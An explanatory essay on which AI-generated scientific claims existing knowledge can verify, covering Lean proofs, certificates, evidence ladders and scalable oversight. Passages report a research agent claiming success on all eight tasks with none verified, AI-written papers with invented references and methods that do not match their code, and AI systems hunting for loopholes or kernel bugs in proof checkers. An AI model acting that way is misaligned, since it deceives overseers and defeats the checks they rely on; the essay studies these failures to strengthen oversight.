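# Which AI-generated scientific claims existing knowledge can verify, and which need experts or experiments

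## What it means to verify a claim from existing knowledge

Verifying a scientific or mathematical claim means finding out whether it is right. Existing knowledge is enough to check some claims. A mathematician can reason from proven theorems, a reviewer can compare a number with the published literature, and an analyst can rerun a calculation on archived data. Other claims need the judgement of someone who knows the field or a new measurement, which in medicine can mean a clinical trial lasting years. Scientists have always had to tell these kinds of claims apart, but artificial intelligence has made this more urgent because large language models (programs trained on text, which now write hypotheses, proofs, analyses and whole papers) produce plausible science with very little effort. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that the labour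 of writing a plausible paper used to work as a rough filter against bad ones, and that AI has weakened this filter without making papers much easier to check. Cory-Wright points out in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that hypotheses now arrive faster than laboratories and peer reviewers can test them.

### Claims, checks and what they rest on

A *claim* is one statement that can be right or wrong by itself, such as "8051 is the product of two primes". A paper contains many claims, but not every sentence is one. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) includes a test that an AI model was told to apply when screening statements for a benchmark: could a third party decide yes or no without guessing? "The new catalyst is better" fails this test, while "The new catalyst gives a higher yield of this product at 80 °C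 than the old one" passes.

An *established result* is one that a check may take as given, such as a proved theorem, an existing dataset, or a finding that other laboratories have replicated, like the melting point of aspirin. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for teaching students to judge AI output, separates checks against documents from checks against measurements. A claim can pass one and fail the other. For example, the cited paper may report the same melting point that the AI system gave, while a sample in the lab melts ten degrees lower. *Chaining* means reaching a verdict on a new claim by linking established results through explicit inferences. For example, if an enzyme stops working above 60 °C and an industrial process runs at 75 °C, the enzyme will not work in that process.

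Automatic checks seldom work on a claim in its author's own words. They usually check an *artefact*, such as a formal theorem, a script or a simulation, and the result of the check is the *verdict*. For example, on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. The claim was that every zero of the zeta function, a function closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers, has real part 1/2, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The artefact was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof assistant (a language in which software can check every step of a proof), and the verdict was acceptance. Verdicts need not be yes or no. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that older versions of two checkers neither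 accepted nor rejected the proof, because they did not support one construction in it. An artefact is *faithful* when it states the same thing as the claim. A theorem about positive whole numbers is not faithful to a claim about all whole numbers, even if its proof is correct.

A *sound check* never accepts a false artefact if its stated assumptions hold. Multiplying 83 by 97 to see whether the product is 8051 is a sound check. Running a program on a hundred inputs is not a sound check that it always works, because it may crash on another input. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers that examined Alpöge's proof have each been formally proved sound, relative to set theory.

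The words "relative to set theory" refer to the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for a verdict to mean anything: software, axioms, definitions, data and instruments. For a melting point, it includes the thermometer and the label on the bottle. For a Lean proof, it has traditionally included the kernel, the small program that does the final checking. Breitner (2026), who wrote one of the two sound checkers and describes its development in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that very few serious kernel bugs had been found until 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. A sound checker makes the trusted base smaller but does not eliminate it.

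### What existing knowledge can and cannot decide

Existing knowledge can *entail* a claim, which means that the claim must be true if the established results are true. For example, arithmetic entails that 8051 is not prime. Existing knowledge can also entail that a claim is false. If a report lists samples of 12, 15 and 18 grams and gives their average as 16 grams, we can tell that the average is wrong without reweighing the samples. Existing knowledge can also settle claims about the physical world when the observations that decide them already exist.

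An *empirical claim* is one whose truth depends on observations, and it is *open* when existing observations do not settle it. Someone then has to make new ones. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) gives the example of an invented diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli". Anyone can propose it in a second, but learning whether it benefits people in general would take years. A very able reasoner might discover that a forgotten dataset bears on the question, but if none does, reasoning cannot replace the missing data.

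Whether a claim follows from existing knowledge depends on which assumptions one accepts. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, stress that most scientific theories do not follow from experiments. Scientists keep the theory that best predicts experimental results, so no amount of data formally proves it. Deduction is possible only after someone adds an assumption such as a probability model. In one of their tasks, ten balls are drawn from a box of 50, and all are black. Across similar boxes, the black fraction has mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.1. The task is to find the probability that the next ball is black. These facts do not determine the answer, which also depends on the shape of the distribution across boxes and on whether each ball goes back into the box. With a beta distribution, a common choice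 for proportions, the probability is about 0.84 if the balls go back and about 0.82 if they stay out. A machine can verify either calculation, but Medvedev and colleagues leave it to a human scientist to judge whether the assumptions describe the actual box.

Facts alone can't settle an *evaluative claim*, which concerns novelty, importance or fitness for a purpose, because it also needs a standard. "This alloy is strong enough" can't be checked until someone specifies the load. If the specification requires a strength of 350 megapascals, a tensile test can settle the claim. A claim of novelty may mean that specialists would find the result surprising, or that no earlier paper in a certain database states it. A search can test only the second. For this reason, Ma treats novelty and significance as partly social judgements and separates them from validity, which is whether evidence and reasoning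 support the claim. Some claims that look purely factual also depend on a standard. For example, "The treatment had no significant effect" presupposes a significance level that someone chose.

A few mathematical statements don't fit this scheme well. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, cannot be proved or disproved from the standard axioms of set theory if those axioms are consistent. Observation can't settle it either, so mathematicians could decide it only by adopting another axiom, which looks more like choosing a standard than discovering a fact.

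### Settled in principle and settled today

A claim can follow from existing knowledge before anyone has a proof of it. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859, and Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, counts more than 160 years of failed attempts to prove it. Yet the hypothesis followed from the axioms all that time. The eventual proof needed no observations, and Sutherland's log shows that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 19 November 2026, however, no available check could have established that the hypothesis was true. Computers could examine zeros one at a time, and a single zero in the wrong place would have refuted it, but there are infinitely many zeros, so no run of successes would have proved it. Alpöge then supplied a proof, which the Lean community certified two days later using the same axioms.

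This example is clearer than a supervisor's ordinary work because we know how it turned out. Until someone proves or refutes a statement, nobody can normally be sure that the axioms decide it. The standard axioms of set theory, for example, don't decide the continuum hypothesis. The practical approach is therefore to sort claims by the checks available now, and to sort them again when a new check or proof appears. Outside mathematics too, two published findings may together imply a third that nobody has yet inferred.

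### Why checking is often cheaper than finding, and when it is not

In the earlier example, one multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are the factors of 8051. Someone who has only the product, and tries the primes in order from 2, reaches 83 on the twenty-third attempt. The gap widens quickly with size. Multiplying two 309-digit primes by the school method takes about 95,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer does in an instant, whereas trial division would have to work through more than 10<sup>300</sup> candidates. Much better methods than trial division exist, but RSA encryption relies on factoring being impractical even with those. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) contrasts the split second that a check takes with a search that is practically impossible. That judgement is about known methods, since nobody has proved that factoring must be hard. It may also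 become outdated. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports a new discovery that affects encryption algorithms in current use, though the agency would not name the algorithms.

The Riemann proof also took far longer to produce than to check. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude, while the fastest checker that Sutherland ran went through the result in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. That speed applies only to the Lean version. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a single reader about twelve working years at ten pages an hour. Wei points out more generally that work done beforehand can make later checking easy, as an answer key does for an exam or good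 test cases do for a program.

Without such a test, checking an answer has less of an advantage over producing one, and sometimes it takes more work. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, another of Wei's examples, takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Checking seems easier in general largely because of the puzzles people choose as examples. Problems in the class computer scientists call NP are by definition those whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. Outside NP, checking can be much harder. Anybody can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

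Turing's theorem limits a person who orders a program less than it seems to, because he does not have to judge every possible program. He can reject any program that comes without a clear argument that it stops, and ask for another. This policy works well when the producer is careless. It works less well when the producer hides a flaw in an argument that looks clear, and if the person checking the argument misses the flaw, he will not know it.

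### Why a supervisor needs to sort claims

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to Amodei and colleagues (2016), who wanted to make good use of limited human oversight in training, and to Bowman and colleagues (2022). The 2022 paper applied the term to systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills.

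An AI system *out-verifies* its supervisors when it finds errors, or confirms correct claims, more reliably than they do. Torres describes a possible example in which readers using AI models reported problems in a 940-page human-written draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis within hours of its appearance, although speed alone does not establish reliability.

Expert time is the scarce item in all of this. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) observes that AI systems can produce candidate solutions faster than experts can review them, and that valid ones are rare in hard problems, so that throwing one away by mistake may lose an important discovery. Rarity also magnifies the harm done by unsound checks. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, a mathematical model of AI-driven discovery, describe a check by two rates: *r*, the share of true candidates that it accepts,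 and *δ*, the share of false ones that it accepts. If a fraction *M* of the candidates are new and true, and a fraction *U* are false, then the ratio of false to true acceptances is roughly

*δU* / *rM*.

If 100 of 10,000 candidate claims are true, a check that accepts 90% of the true claims (*r* = 0.9) and 5% of the false ones (*δ* = 0.05) lets through 90 true claims and 495 false ones. If the easy discoveries run out and only 10 candidates are true, the same check lets through 9 true claims and about 500 false ones. Avestimehr and colleagues set *δ* to zero and *r* to one for formal proofs. They assume some error of both kinds for experiments and simulations on new molecules, and an *r* close to zero for the most novel hypotheses, whose tests may need years or instruments that do not exist yet. A supervisor can therefore learn little from the label "verified" without knowing which kind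 of check produced it.

Sorting also determines *escalation*, which means sending a claim from an automatic check to a person or an experiment. An expert who repeats a multiplication wastes time, and one who approves the bison diet because the argument for it reads well has not verified it. Claims will still need sorting when systems can verify them better than people can. Supervisors can rely on a sound check without following the proof, provided that the artefact represents the claim faithfully and the trusted base is correct. But even the best reasoner cannot settle an open claim without data, and no system can check whether an alloy is strong enough until someone specifies the load it must bear.

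## Splitting a result into claims and sorting them by the check each one admits

An AI system seldom returns a single claim. It returns a report in which a calculation, a citation, a prediction and a judgement may share one paragraph, and no single check covers all of them. Suppose a system sends its supervisor this invented report, under the title "A new treatment target for disease X":

> In public data from 400 patients and 400 healthy people, gene G is on average 1.8 times as active in the patients' blood cells, after adjustment for age. G switches on an inflammatory pathway, as a 2019 paper found, and this explains its link with the disease. Drug D blocks G and should therefore help patients. The finding is new and important.

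To sort a result, the supervisor first freezes the wording and splits the text into single claims. For each claim, the supervisor lists what it depends on, names the strongest check available, and records what that check leaves open. The supervisor then sends whatever is still open to a person or an experiment.

### From a paragraph to a list of claims

Freezing the wording means copying each sentence exactly and deciding what its vague words mean before anyone checks it. "Link" could mean that high activity of G and disease X occur together, or that G helps to cause X. If a checker confirms the first meaning and then writes that G contributes to X, the checker has approved a claim that nobody checked. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, calls this shift from a supported claim to a stronger one *claim drift*. Li also separates what a sentence literally states from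 what its framing implies. The title could suggest that a treatment is near even if every sentence about gene G is true, so the title belongs on the list too.

In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited AI research in three areas of computing for conclusions that did not match what the system had tested or that nobody could compare with a record. The rate of such conclusions was between 3.6% and 16.7% for their own system, and higher for each of three competitors in every comparison. Their system did better mainly because it had fewer unverifiable records, so the audit is better evidence for careful record-keeping than for more accurate conclusions.

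The next step is to split the result into separate claims. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that carries out much of this procedure on research papers. It divides a statement whenever the parts need different evidence or could receive different verdicts, and it confirms that the source text of each claim appears in the paper. By this rule, the sentence about the pathway contains three claims: the 2019 paper reports that G switches on the pathway, G does so in the patients' cells, and the pathway explains the link with X. *SciLens* (2026), a system that checks claims against tables and other evidence, separates the parts that a table can settle from "background" parts such as mechanisms. The background parts don't need support from the table, but they must not contradict it. A sentence could therefore pass with its mechanism unchecked, unless someone lists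 the mechanism as a separate claim.

Each claim then needs a list of what it depends on. *Paper Pilot* (2026), a system for drafting manuscripts, distinguishes between evidence from the literature, which supports claims about earlier work, and evidence from a paper's own computations, which supports its own results. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) sets out a chain of evidence for each of four types of claim. A citation must lead to a real source with matching content, a number must lead to a recorded output, and a description of a method must lead to the code. A conclusion must follow from other claims of these types. The scheme leaves out theoretical properties and qualitative observations because those need expertise that is harder to automate.

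The prediction about drug D depends on the most conditions. G must contribute to the disease rather than merely respond to it, D must block G in the right tissue at a tolerable dose, and blocking G must improve the health of people who are already ill. In *From Formulation to Articulation*, a study of AI-assisted information theory, Tian and Narayanan (2026) judge a result by its "weakest indispensable link". That link sets only an upper limit on the chance that the whole result is right. If a conclusion needs four independent links, each with a 90% chance of being right, all four hold only about 66% of the time.

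### Naming the check and what it leaves open

A check counts only if it tests the claim as written. Yue and colleagues accept a run of a paper's code as evidence only if

(*d<sub>o</sub>*, *m<sub>o</sub>*, *θ<sub>o</sub>*) = (*d<sub>c</sub>*, *m<sub>c</sub>*, *θ<sub>c</sub>*),

where *d* is the dataset, *m* the metric and *θ* the model, the subscript *o* marks the run, and *c* marks the claim. A run that finishes without errors on a newer release of the gene data, with 380 patients instead of 400, does not test the published figure.

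Even a check that fits the claim does not fully establish it. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) presents a program that searches the result files behind AI-written papers for the numbers the papers report. In one paper, the value 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting. Human annotators agreed that the number was present but was not the result the sentence described. The top level of a scale in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) is far more demanding. It requires trusted parties to attest publicly that they regenerated a result with several AI agents. The agents could still share a bug, or the original observations could be corrupt. Li proposes writing down, beside each claim that the evidence supports, the stronger claim that it does not support.

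The remaining claims then go to someone who can deal with them, and each label should make clear why. FactReview marks a claim as Flawed if no reasonable explanation from the authors could resolve the problem, Questioned if an answer might, and Unverified if the evidence is insufficient, in which case it lists the missing materials. A neuroimaging platform described in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) uses six states for claims, including "qualified" and "deferred", and passes unresolved decisions to people. Whether a remaining claim is worth an expert's time is a separate question.

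Applied to the gene report, the procedure gives ten claims:

| Claim | Strongest check available now | What a pass leaves open | Where the remainder goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| In this dataset, G is 1.8 times as active in patients | Re-run the analysis | Errors in the measurements or diagnoses | The people who collected the data |
| The analysis adjusted for age | Read and run the code | Other differences, such as smoking or medication | A statistician |
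| G is more active in patients generally | Repeat the analysis on an independent dataset, if one exists | Whether the disease or its treatment raises G | New patient samples |
| The 2019 paper reports that G switches on the pathway | Read the paper | Whether its finding is right | A search for replications |
| G switches on the pathway in patients' cells | Published experiments on the same cells, if any | Whether the effect is large enough to matter | A laboratory experiment |
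| The pathway explains the link with X | Existing experiments that changed G and measured signs of disease, if any | Other routes from G to X | A new intervention experiment |
| D blocks G | Published laboratory tests of D | The dose that people tolerate | A pharmacologist |
| D will help patients | Completed trials of D in X, if any | Patients unlike those in the trials | A clinical trial |
| No earlier paper reports the link | A search of named databases | Papers elsewhere, or under another name for G | A specialist in X |
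| The finding is important | None until someone sets a standard | Whether the standard is a good one | Clinicians or funders |

Existing knowledge can settle the dataset's ratio, the adjustment for age and the content of the 2019 paper, and it can probably settle whether D blocks G. The three claims about patients generally, about their cells and about the explanation depend on whether suitable data already exist. A search can refute the claim of novelty by finding one earlier paper, but it can't fully establish it. The prediction about patients is open unless someone has already run a trial, and the claim of importance is a value judgment. The words "if any" in the table matter because two supervisors with different access to data could properly sort the same claim differently.

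To test how well a program can do such sorting, Yue and colleagues gave FactReview 300 papers and compared its labels with those of human annotators. It labelled 6.8% of the flawed or questionable claims as Supported, compared with 15.3% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had the same instructions and budget. This caution also led it to confirm fewer of the claims that the annotators considered supported, 77.6% compared with Codex's 81.7%. Overall, its labels matched the annotators' on 79.2% of claims. The comparison may favour FactReview slightly, because the annotators started from claims that its own pipeline had extracted, though they removed invalid ones and added those it had missed. Most of the papers with a named venue came from machine learning, where authors often publish code, so the results are weaker evidence of how well it would label a claim like the one about drug D.

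### The eight-tier ladder

To name the strongest check, a supervisor needs a way to compare checks. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, ranks them in eight tiers by whether a pass entails that the claim is true and by how hard it is for a system to pass without being right. The examples in the right-hand column apply these tiers to the gene report.

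| Tier | Check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Formal verifier, such as a proof assistant | Proving that the statistical test has its stated error rate under its assumptions |
| II | Executable test, or a score for each reasoning step | Re-running the analysis |
| III | Physical measurement or simulator | Measuring G in new blood samples |
| IV | Comparison with a cited source | Reading the 2019 paper |
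| V | Learned or proxy score | A model trained to predict which drugs work |
| VI | Judgement of a human expert | A specialist's view of whether the pathway explains X |
| VII | Agreement among AI agents, or activity logs | Five agents voting that the report is right |
| VIII | The model's opinion of its own work | The system rating its own report |

Only Tier I is sound, and in Tier II a correct number can still come from a wrong mechanism. Agreement among AI agents ranks low because models with similar training can share the same mistake, and a unanimous vote then adds confidence but no evidence. For the model's own opinion, Ding and colleagues cite an audit of a research agent that reported success on all eight of its tasks, though none of the successes had been verified. They also observe that most AI research agents rely on the lower tiers, and that relatively few work in the fields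 with the strongest checks, such as theorem proving.

### One system, several tiers

The ladder ranks checks rather than systems because one system can make claims that need different checks. Ding and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs telescopes. Follow-up observations test where it chose to point them, so that choice is Tier III, but nothing in that loop tests its interpretation of a spectrum, which is Tier VI or lower. An agent that designs chips may pass a hidden test of its circuit description (Tier II) and then rely on a model's assessment of the layout (Tier VIII). For a theorem prover, only the proof is Tier I. Whether the formal theorem accurately states the original conjecture is a separate claim with a weaker check.

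Papers written by AI systems vary in the same way. Meng and colleagues examined 75 of them, 15 from each of five systems. In the worst cases, only 42% of a system's papers reported a score that a rerun reproduced, 21% of references were invented, and the described method matched the code in only 20% of papers. Their own system did best, with no invented references among 337, but one of its 15 papers still described a method that its code did not implement, so references and methods need separate checks.

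Readers still tend to judge a report as a whole. Ding and colleagues warn that the best-checked claim can "launder credibility onto the interpretive sub-claim riding alongside it". In the gene report, this could happen once someone re-runs the script, gets exactly 1.8 and marks the whole report "reproduced", including the sentence about drug D. The successful rerun justifies some extra confidence in D, because a failed one would have removed the basis for the prediction. But it did not test whether G causes the disease, whether D reaches the right tissue or whether patients improve.

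Li describes the case of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that proposes, makes and analyses inorganic compounds. One widely repeated account credited it with discovering 43 new materials, which was easy to believe because the robots had produced physical samples and real measurements. But establishing that a sample was a new material also required identifying its crystal phase correctly and comparing it with existing databases. After a correction to the original paper, Li considers it safe to credit A-Lab with an automated workflow for making target compounds, and leaves the number of new materials to independent review. Labels such as "reproduced", "measured" or "proved" should therefore be attached to individual claims, never to the report that contains them.

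### Should a matching citation outrank an expert?

Ding and colleagues put comparison with a source in Tier IV, two tiers above expert judgement, because the source is independent of the AI system, which can mislead an expert with persuasive prose but can't change a published paper. This order is clearly right for claims about what a paper reports, since opening the paper is better than asking a specialist to remember it.

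The order is much less convincing for the claim that the finding is true, because a system that can't change a paper can still choose which one to cite. Suppose twenty groups tested whether G switches on the pathway, and it does not. At the usual 5% significance level, one of them would report a false positive on average. A system that cites that group's paper passes the citation check, though a specialist may know about the other nineteen results. Ma, reviewing benchmarks for checking scientific claims, also points out that the task becomes much harder when the evidence covers only part of a claim's scope, as it would if the 2019 experiment used mouse liver cells. *Known Good, Known Bad* addresses this with a check of whether the source supports, qualifies or conflicts with the exact claim. Deciding between these often requires an expert, so the Tier IV check may include a Tier VI judgement.

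Ding and colleagues partly concede the point. They write that a correct citation does not guarantee a correct conclusion, since an AI diagnosis can cite a real shadow on a chest X-ray and still name the wrong disease. They discuss this kind of grounding among the lowest tiers, even though source comparison is the only check in Tier IV. They also list learned reward models under Tier II in the appendix but under Tier V in the main text.

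These inconsistencies suggest that a check can rank higher on one criterion and lower on the other, and that no single order suits every claim. Re-running the script is the better check on the ratio of 1.8 in the public dataset, but measuring new blood samples is the better check on the claim that G is more active in patients generally, even though it is a tier lower. A supervisor should therefore discard every check that does not bear on the claim, then use the ladder only to compare the rest. Even then, an expert's place on the ladder depends on how often that kind of expert is right about that kind of question, which the ladder does not measure.

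### What 24 research systems let a reviewer check

A strong check is useful only if the supervisor has the materials for it. Ding and colleagues searched several databases for AI research agents from 2023 to June 2026, found 125 distinct records and included 35 works. They read 26 of these in full and recorded what each disclosed. Two of the 26 were studies or position papers, leaving 24 systems that someone could in principle run. Five of the 24 came from chemistry and materials science, and the rest from AI and computing.

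The survey found released code for 20 of the 24 systems (83%), but only nine (38%) had released random seeds, which fix a program's random choices, or execution traces, which record what it did. Nine systems had a reported method for checking whether their results were new, but the survey found no independent evidence that any such method was reliable. Sixteen (67%) came with an explanation of how the reported results were selected. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a good result was typical or the best of many attempts.

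These rates are less certain than they look. One person coded the systems, and a second recoded a random sample of ten on four of the more subjective dimensions. They agreed on 90% of the entries for released materials, 60% for novelty checks and result selection, and 50% for degree of autonomy. Ding and colleagues therefore treat the novelty figure as a sign of direction rather than a precise rate. The second coder read only abstracts, which according to the survey rarely mention code or seeds, so it's hard to know what even the 90% measures. Nobody tested whether the released code runs. With 24 systems, changing one entry moves a rate by about four percentage points, but the gap between 20 systems with code and nine with seeds or traces would remain after several such changes.

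The gap may not matter much for the gene report. An ordinary average on a fixed dataset involves no random choices, so the code and data are enough to reproduce it. The gap matters more if the system tried fifty genes and fifty definitions of disease before reporting G. The code for the final analysis would still reproduce the ratio of 1.8, but only the traces would show the other attempts.

### Levels for proofs and levels for wording

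Tian and Narayanan use a narrower scale that records which check a mathematical argument has actually received. At A-0, nobody has completely checked the essential reasoning. At A-1, the authors or their collaborators have done so, and at A-2 an independent expert has. At A-3, a proof assistant has checked a formal version. A separate scale for computations runs from N-0 to N-3. N-1 means ordinary numerical evidence, N-2 means a rigorous certificate, and N-3 means a certificate that someone has independently replayed or formally verified.

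Grading the computation and the argument separately shows when a well-checked computation accompanies an unchecked argument. Dimitris Papailiopoulos used AI agents to approximate the capacity of the binary deletion channel, meaning the highest rate at which information can pass reliably through a channel that drops bits at random. His finite calculations had rigorous certificates (N-2), but he wrote that he did not fully understand the proof connecting them to the capacity. Tian and Narayanan infer A-0 for the argument and treat the whole result as provisional. A paper by Mahdavifar and Beirami contains both a theorem that reaches A-3 and a conjecture supported only by numerical searches (N-1). Of the 24 results in Tian and Narayanan's comparison, seven reach A-3, while for nine, too little is disclosed to assign any A-level.

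This scale ranks an independent expert directly below a proof assistant, whereas Ding and colleagues put expert judgement in Tier VI. The difference makes sense because a mathematician can in principle inspect every step of a proof, but a specialist who reads the gene report can't see whether G causes disease inside a patient. The A-levels suit claims that follow from reasoning alone, so in the gene report they would apply to little besides the statistical theory.

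Li's ladder ranks the claims themselves, from a computational candidate to a finding fit for use. It has seven levels, here with wording that each could allow for drug D:

| Level | Evidence | Permitted wording |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Plausible and consistent with the literature | D might help patients with X |
| L1 | Model or simulation | A model predicts that D reduces inflammation in X |
| L2 | Controlled experiment | D reduced inflammation in our cell cultures |
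| L3 | Independent data or laboratory | A second laboratory found the same effect |
| L4 | Interventions that identify a cause | D reduces inflammation by blocking G |
| L5 | Replication in many contexts | Blocking G reduces inflammation under the following conditions |
| L6 | Evidence of safety and efficacy in use | D is a safe and effective treatment for X |

In Li's terms, evidence *E* licenses a claim *C* when *E* provides the support that *C* requires. If it doesn't, the author can collect more evidence or weaken the claim. A licensed claim may still be false, because a licence means only that the evidence supports it. Li applies this to Co-Scientist, Google's system for generating hypotheses, which proposed existing drugs as treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia. Some of them acted against leukaemia cells in the laboratory. That result licenses a claim about those drugs in those cell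 lines, but is far too little to license "discovered new treatments". The gene report's prediction has even less support, since nobody has tested D against X in a model or in cell culture. Its licensed wording is L0, although a second dataset could raise the association between G and X to L3.

Li offers the ladder as a conceptual template and expects each field to set its own requirements. Li also judges, without having done a count, that most AI science now has evidence at L1 to L3 while public descriptions drift towards L4 to L6. A result can meet the levels out of order. A laboratory can identify a cause by intervention before anyone replicates the experiment, and a trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained its main mechanism in 1971. A good trial of drug D could therefore settle whether it helps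 patients even if the report's explanation involving gene G turned out to be wrong.

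## Proof checkers: claims that follow from axioms

Ding and colleagues reserve the top tier of their ladder for formal verifiers because only these are sound. Formal verifiers check claims that follow from axioms, including mathematical theorems and statements about programs, such as "this algorithm always stops". AI companies used one such tool, Lean, for their largest mathematical results of 2026. Lean takes a formal statement and a proof, checks every inference, and accepts or rejects the whole proof.

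### A theorem in Lean

Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. Every even number is twice some whole number, so the claim holds if 2*a* + 2*b* is always twice a whole number, and that number is *a* + *b*. In Lean:

```lean
theorem double_sum (a b : Nat) : 2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * (a + b) := by
  rw [Nat.mul_add]
```

The word `theorem` begins a new result, and `double_sum` is the name later proofs can use for it. The part in brackets introduces two arbitrary natural numbers, so the theorem applies to every pair. The statement is between the next colon and `:=`, and everything after `:=` is the proof. The word `by` introduces tactics, which are commands that construct a proof. The tactic `rw` (for "rewrite") replaces an expression with an equal one, and `Nat.mul_add` is the theorem from Lean's library that *k*(*m* + *n*) = *km* + *kn*. Rewriting the right-hand side gives 2*a* +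 2*b*, which matches the left-hand side and finishes the proof.

Tactics are a convenient way to produce a proof term, which is a complete expression in Lean's language. The kernel checks this term regardless of how anyone found it. Every expression in Lean has a type. The type of the number 3 is `Nat`, and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. When a term applies this function to an expression, the kernel checks that the expression has type P and, if so, assigns type Q to the result. It works through the whole term this way, then compares the final type with the statement of the theorem. A bug in a tactic can therefore prevent a user from finishing a proof, but it can't make a correct kernel accept an invalid one.

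The verdict depends on what the proof builds on. Importing `Nat.mul_add` adds no new assumption, because the kernel has already checked it. But if someone had defined `+` oddly, the theorem would be a true statement about that odd operation, not about ordinary addition. The verdict also depends on Lean's three standard axioms. The first treats two statements as equal when each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians group objects into classes and treat the members of a class as the same. The third is a form of the axiom of choice, which supplies an element of any collection known not to be empty.

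### Gaps, added axioms and borrowed trust

People who write long proofs need to leave parts for later, and Lean lets them do so with the word `sorry`, which stands in for any missing proof:

```lean
theorem all_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n = 2 * k := by
  sorry

theorem one_even : ∃ k, 1 = 2 * k := all_even 1
```

The first theorem falsely states that every natural number is even, and Lean accepts it with a warning. The second applies the first to the number 1. It is also false, but Lean accepts it without a warning because its own proof contains no `sorry`. A reader who looks only at the last theorem of a long file could miss the gap. The command `#print axioms one_even` reveals the gap by listing every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems.

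Users can also declare their own axioms. A mathematician might reasonably do this to explore what would follow from an unproved conjecture. But a single false axiom, such as 0 = 1, makes every statement provable. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a subtler shortcut, a tactic called `native_decide`, which hands part of the checking to Lean's compiler. Trusting the proof then requires trusting the compiler too, which is a much larger program than the kernel.

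A supervisor can quickly check a Lean proof for `sorry`, added axioms and `native_decide`. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten mathematical results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that its model wrote a Lean proof of each, and noze found none of the three in the ten main files. Elsewhere in the release, `sorry` stands in place of a proof in files used by a tool called comparator, which checks that a submitted proof establishes the same theorem from permitted axioms only. Comparator doesn't check whether the theorem is faithful to the author's claim.

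### Why an untrusted system may look for the proof

Suppose a referee wrongly accepts 5% of flawed arguments, and an AI system submits 100 different arguments for a false claim. If the referee's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one argument gets through is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 99.4%. A sound proof checker accepts none of them, however many the system submits. Proof checkers therefore suit AI systems that make many mistakes. The system can guess, use the error message to revise, and try again, and failed attempts use only computing time. A proof that passes is valid even if the system is dishonest or doesn't understand the subject.

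The argument depends on the check actually being sound. A system that searches hard for anything the software will accept may find a loophole before it finds a proof. The loophole can be a bug in the kernel itself, and Breitner describes AI models discovering such bugs. Supervisors can reduce this risk by fixing the statement before the search starts and listing the permitted axioms. They can also run the finished proof through several independently written kernels, so that a false proof would have to exploit a bug in every one.

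### Exact certificates and exhaustive checks

Some claims have proofs simple enough to check without a proof assistant. An *exact certificate* is a piece of data that lets a short calculation confirm a claim. For example, the factors 83 and 97 are a certificate that 8051 is not prime. Certificates can also settle claims about infinitely many cases. Writing *x*² − 6*x* + 10 as (*x* − 3)² + 1 shows that it is positive for every real number *x*, since a square is never negative. Finding such a form for a large polynomial may take a powerful solver, but anyone can check it by multiplying out the brackets.

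Numerical solvers usually round, so the sum of squares they return might differ from the original polynomial in the ninth decimal place. If the polynomial comes very close to zero, that difference could hide a negative value. The certificate counts as a proof only after someone replaces the rounded decimals with exact numbers, such as fractions, or proves a bound on the error.

An *exhaustive check* tries every case when there are finitely many of them. The claim that no square number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 covers infinitely many squares, but checking four cases is enough. Every whole number has the form 4*k* + *r*, where *r* is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and its square leaves the same remainder as *r*². The four remainders are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the claim is true. The check consists of the argument that four cases are enough and the calculation for each case. A program that mistakenly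 skips a case can also report no counterexample, so its report is reliable only if the program is correct.

Proving that something is impossible can take far more data than proving that it is possible. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied whether one can colour the whole numbers from 1 to *n* with two colours so that no solution of *a*² + *b*² = *c*² has all three numbers in one colour. They showed that this is possible up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. A single colouring proves the first result, while the proof of the second took about 200 terabytes because it had to rule out every colouring. A simple program can check both proofs, although they are too long for a person to check by hand.

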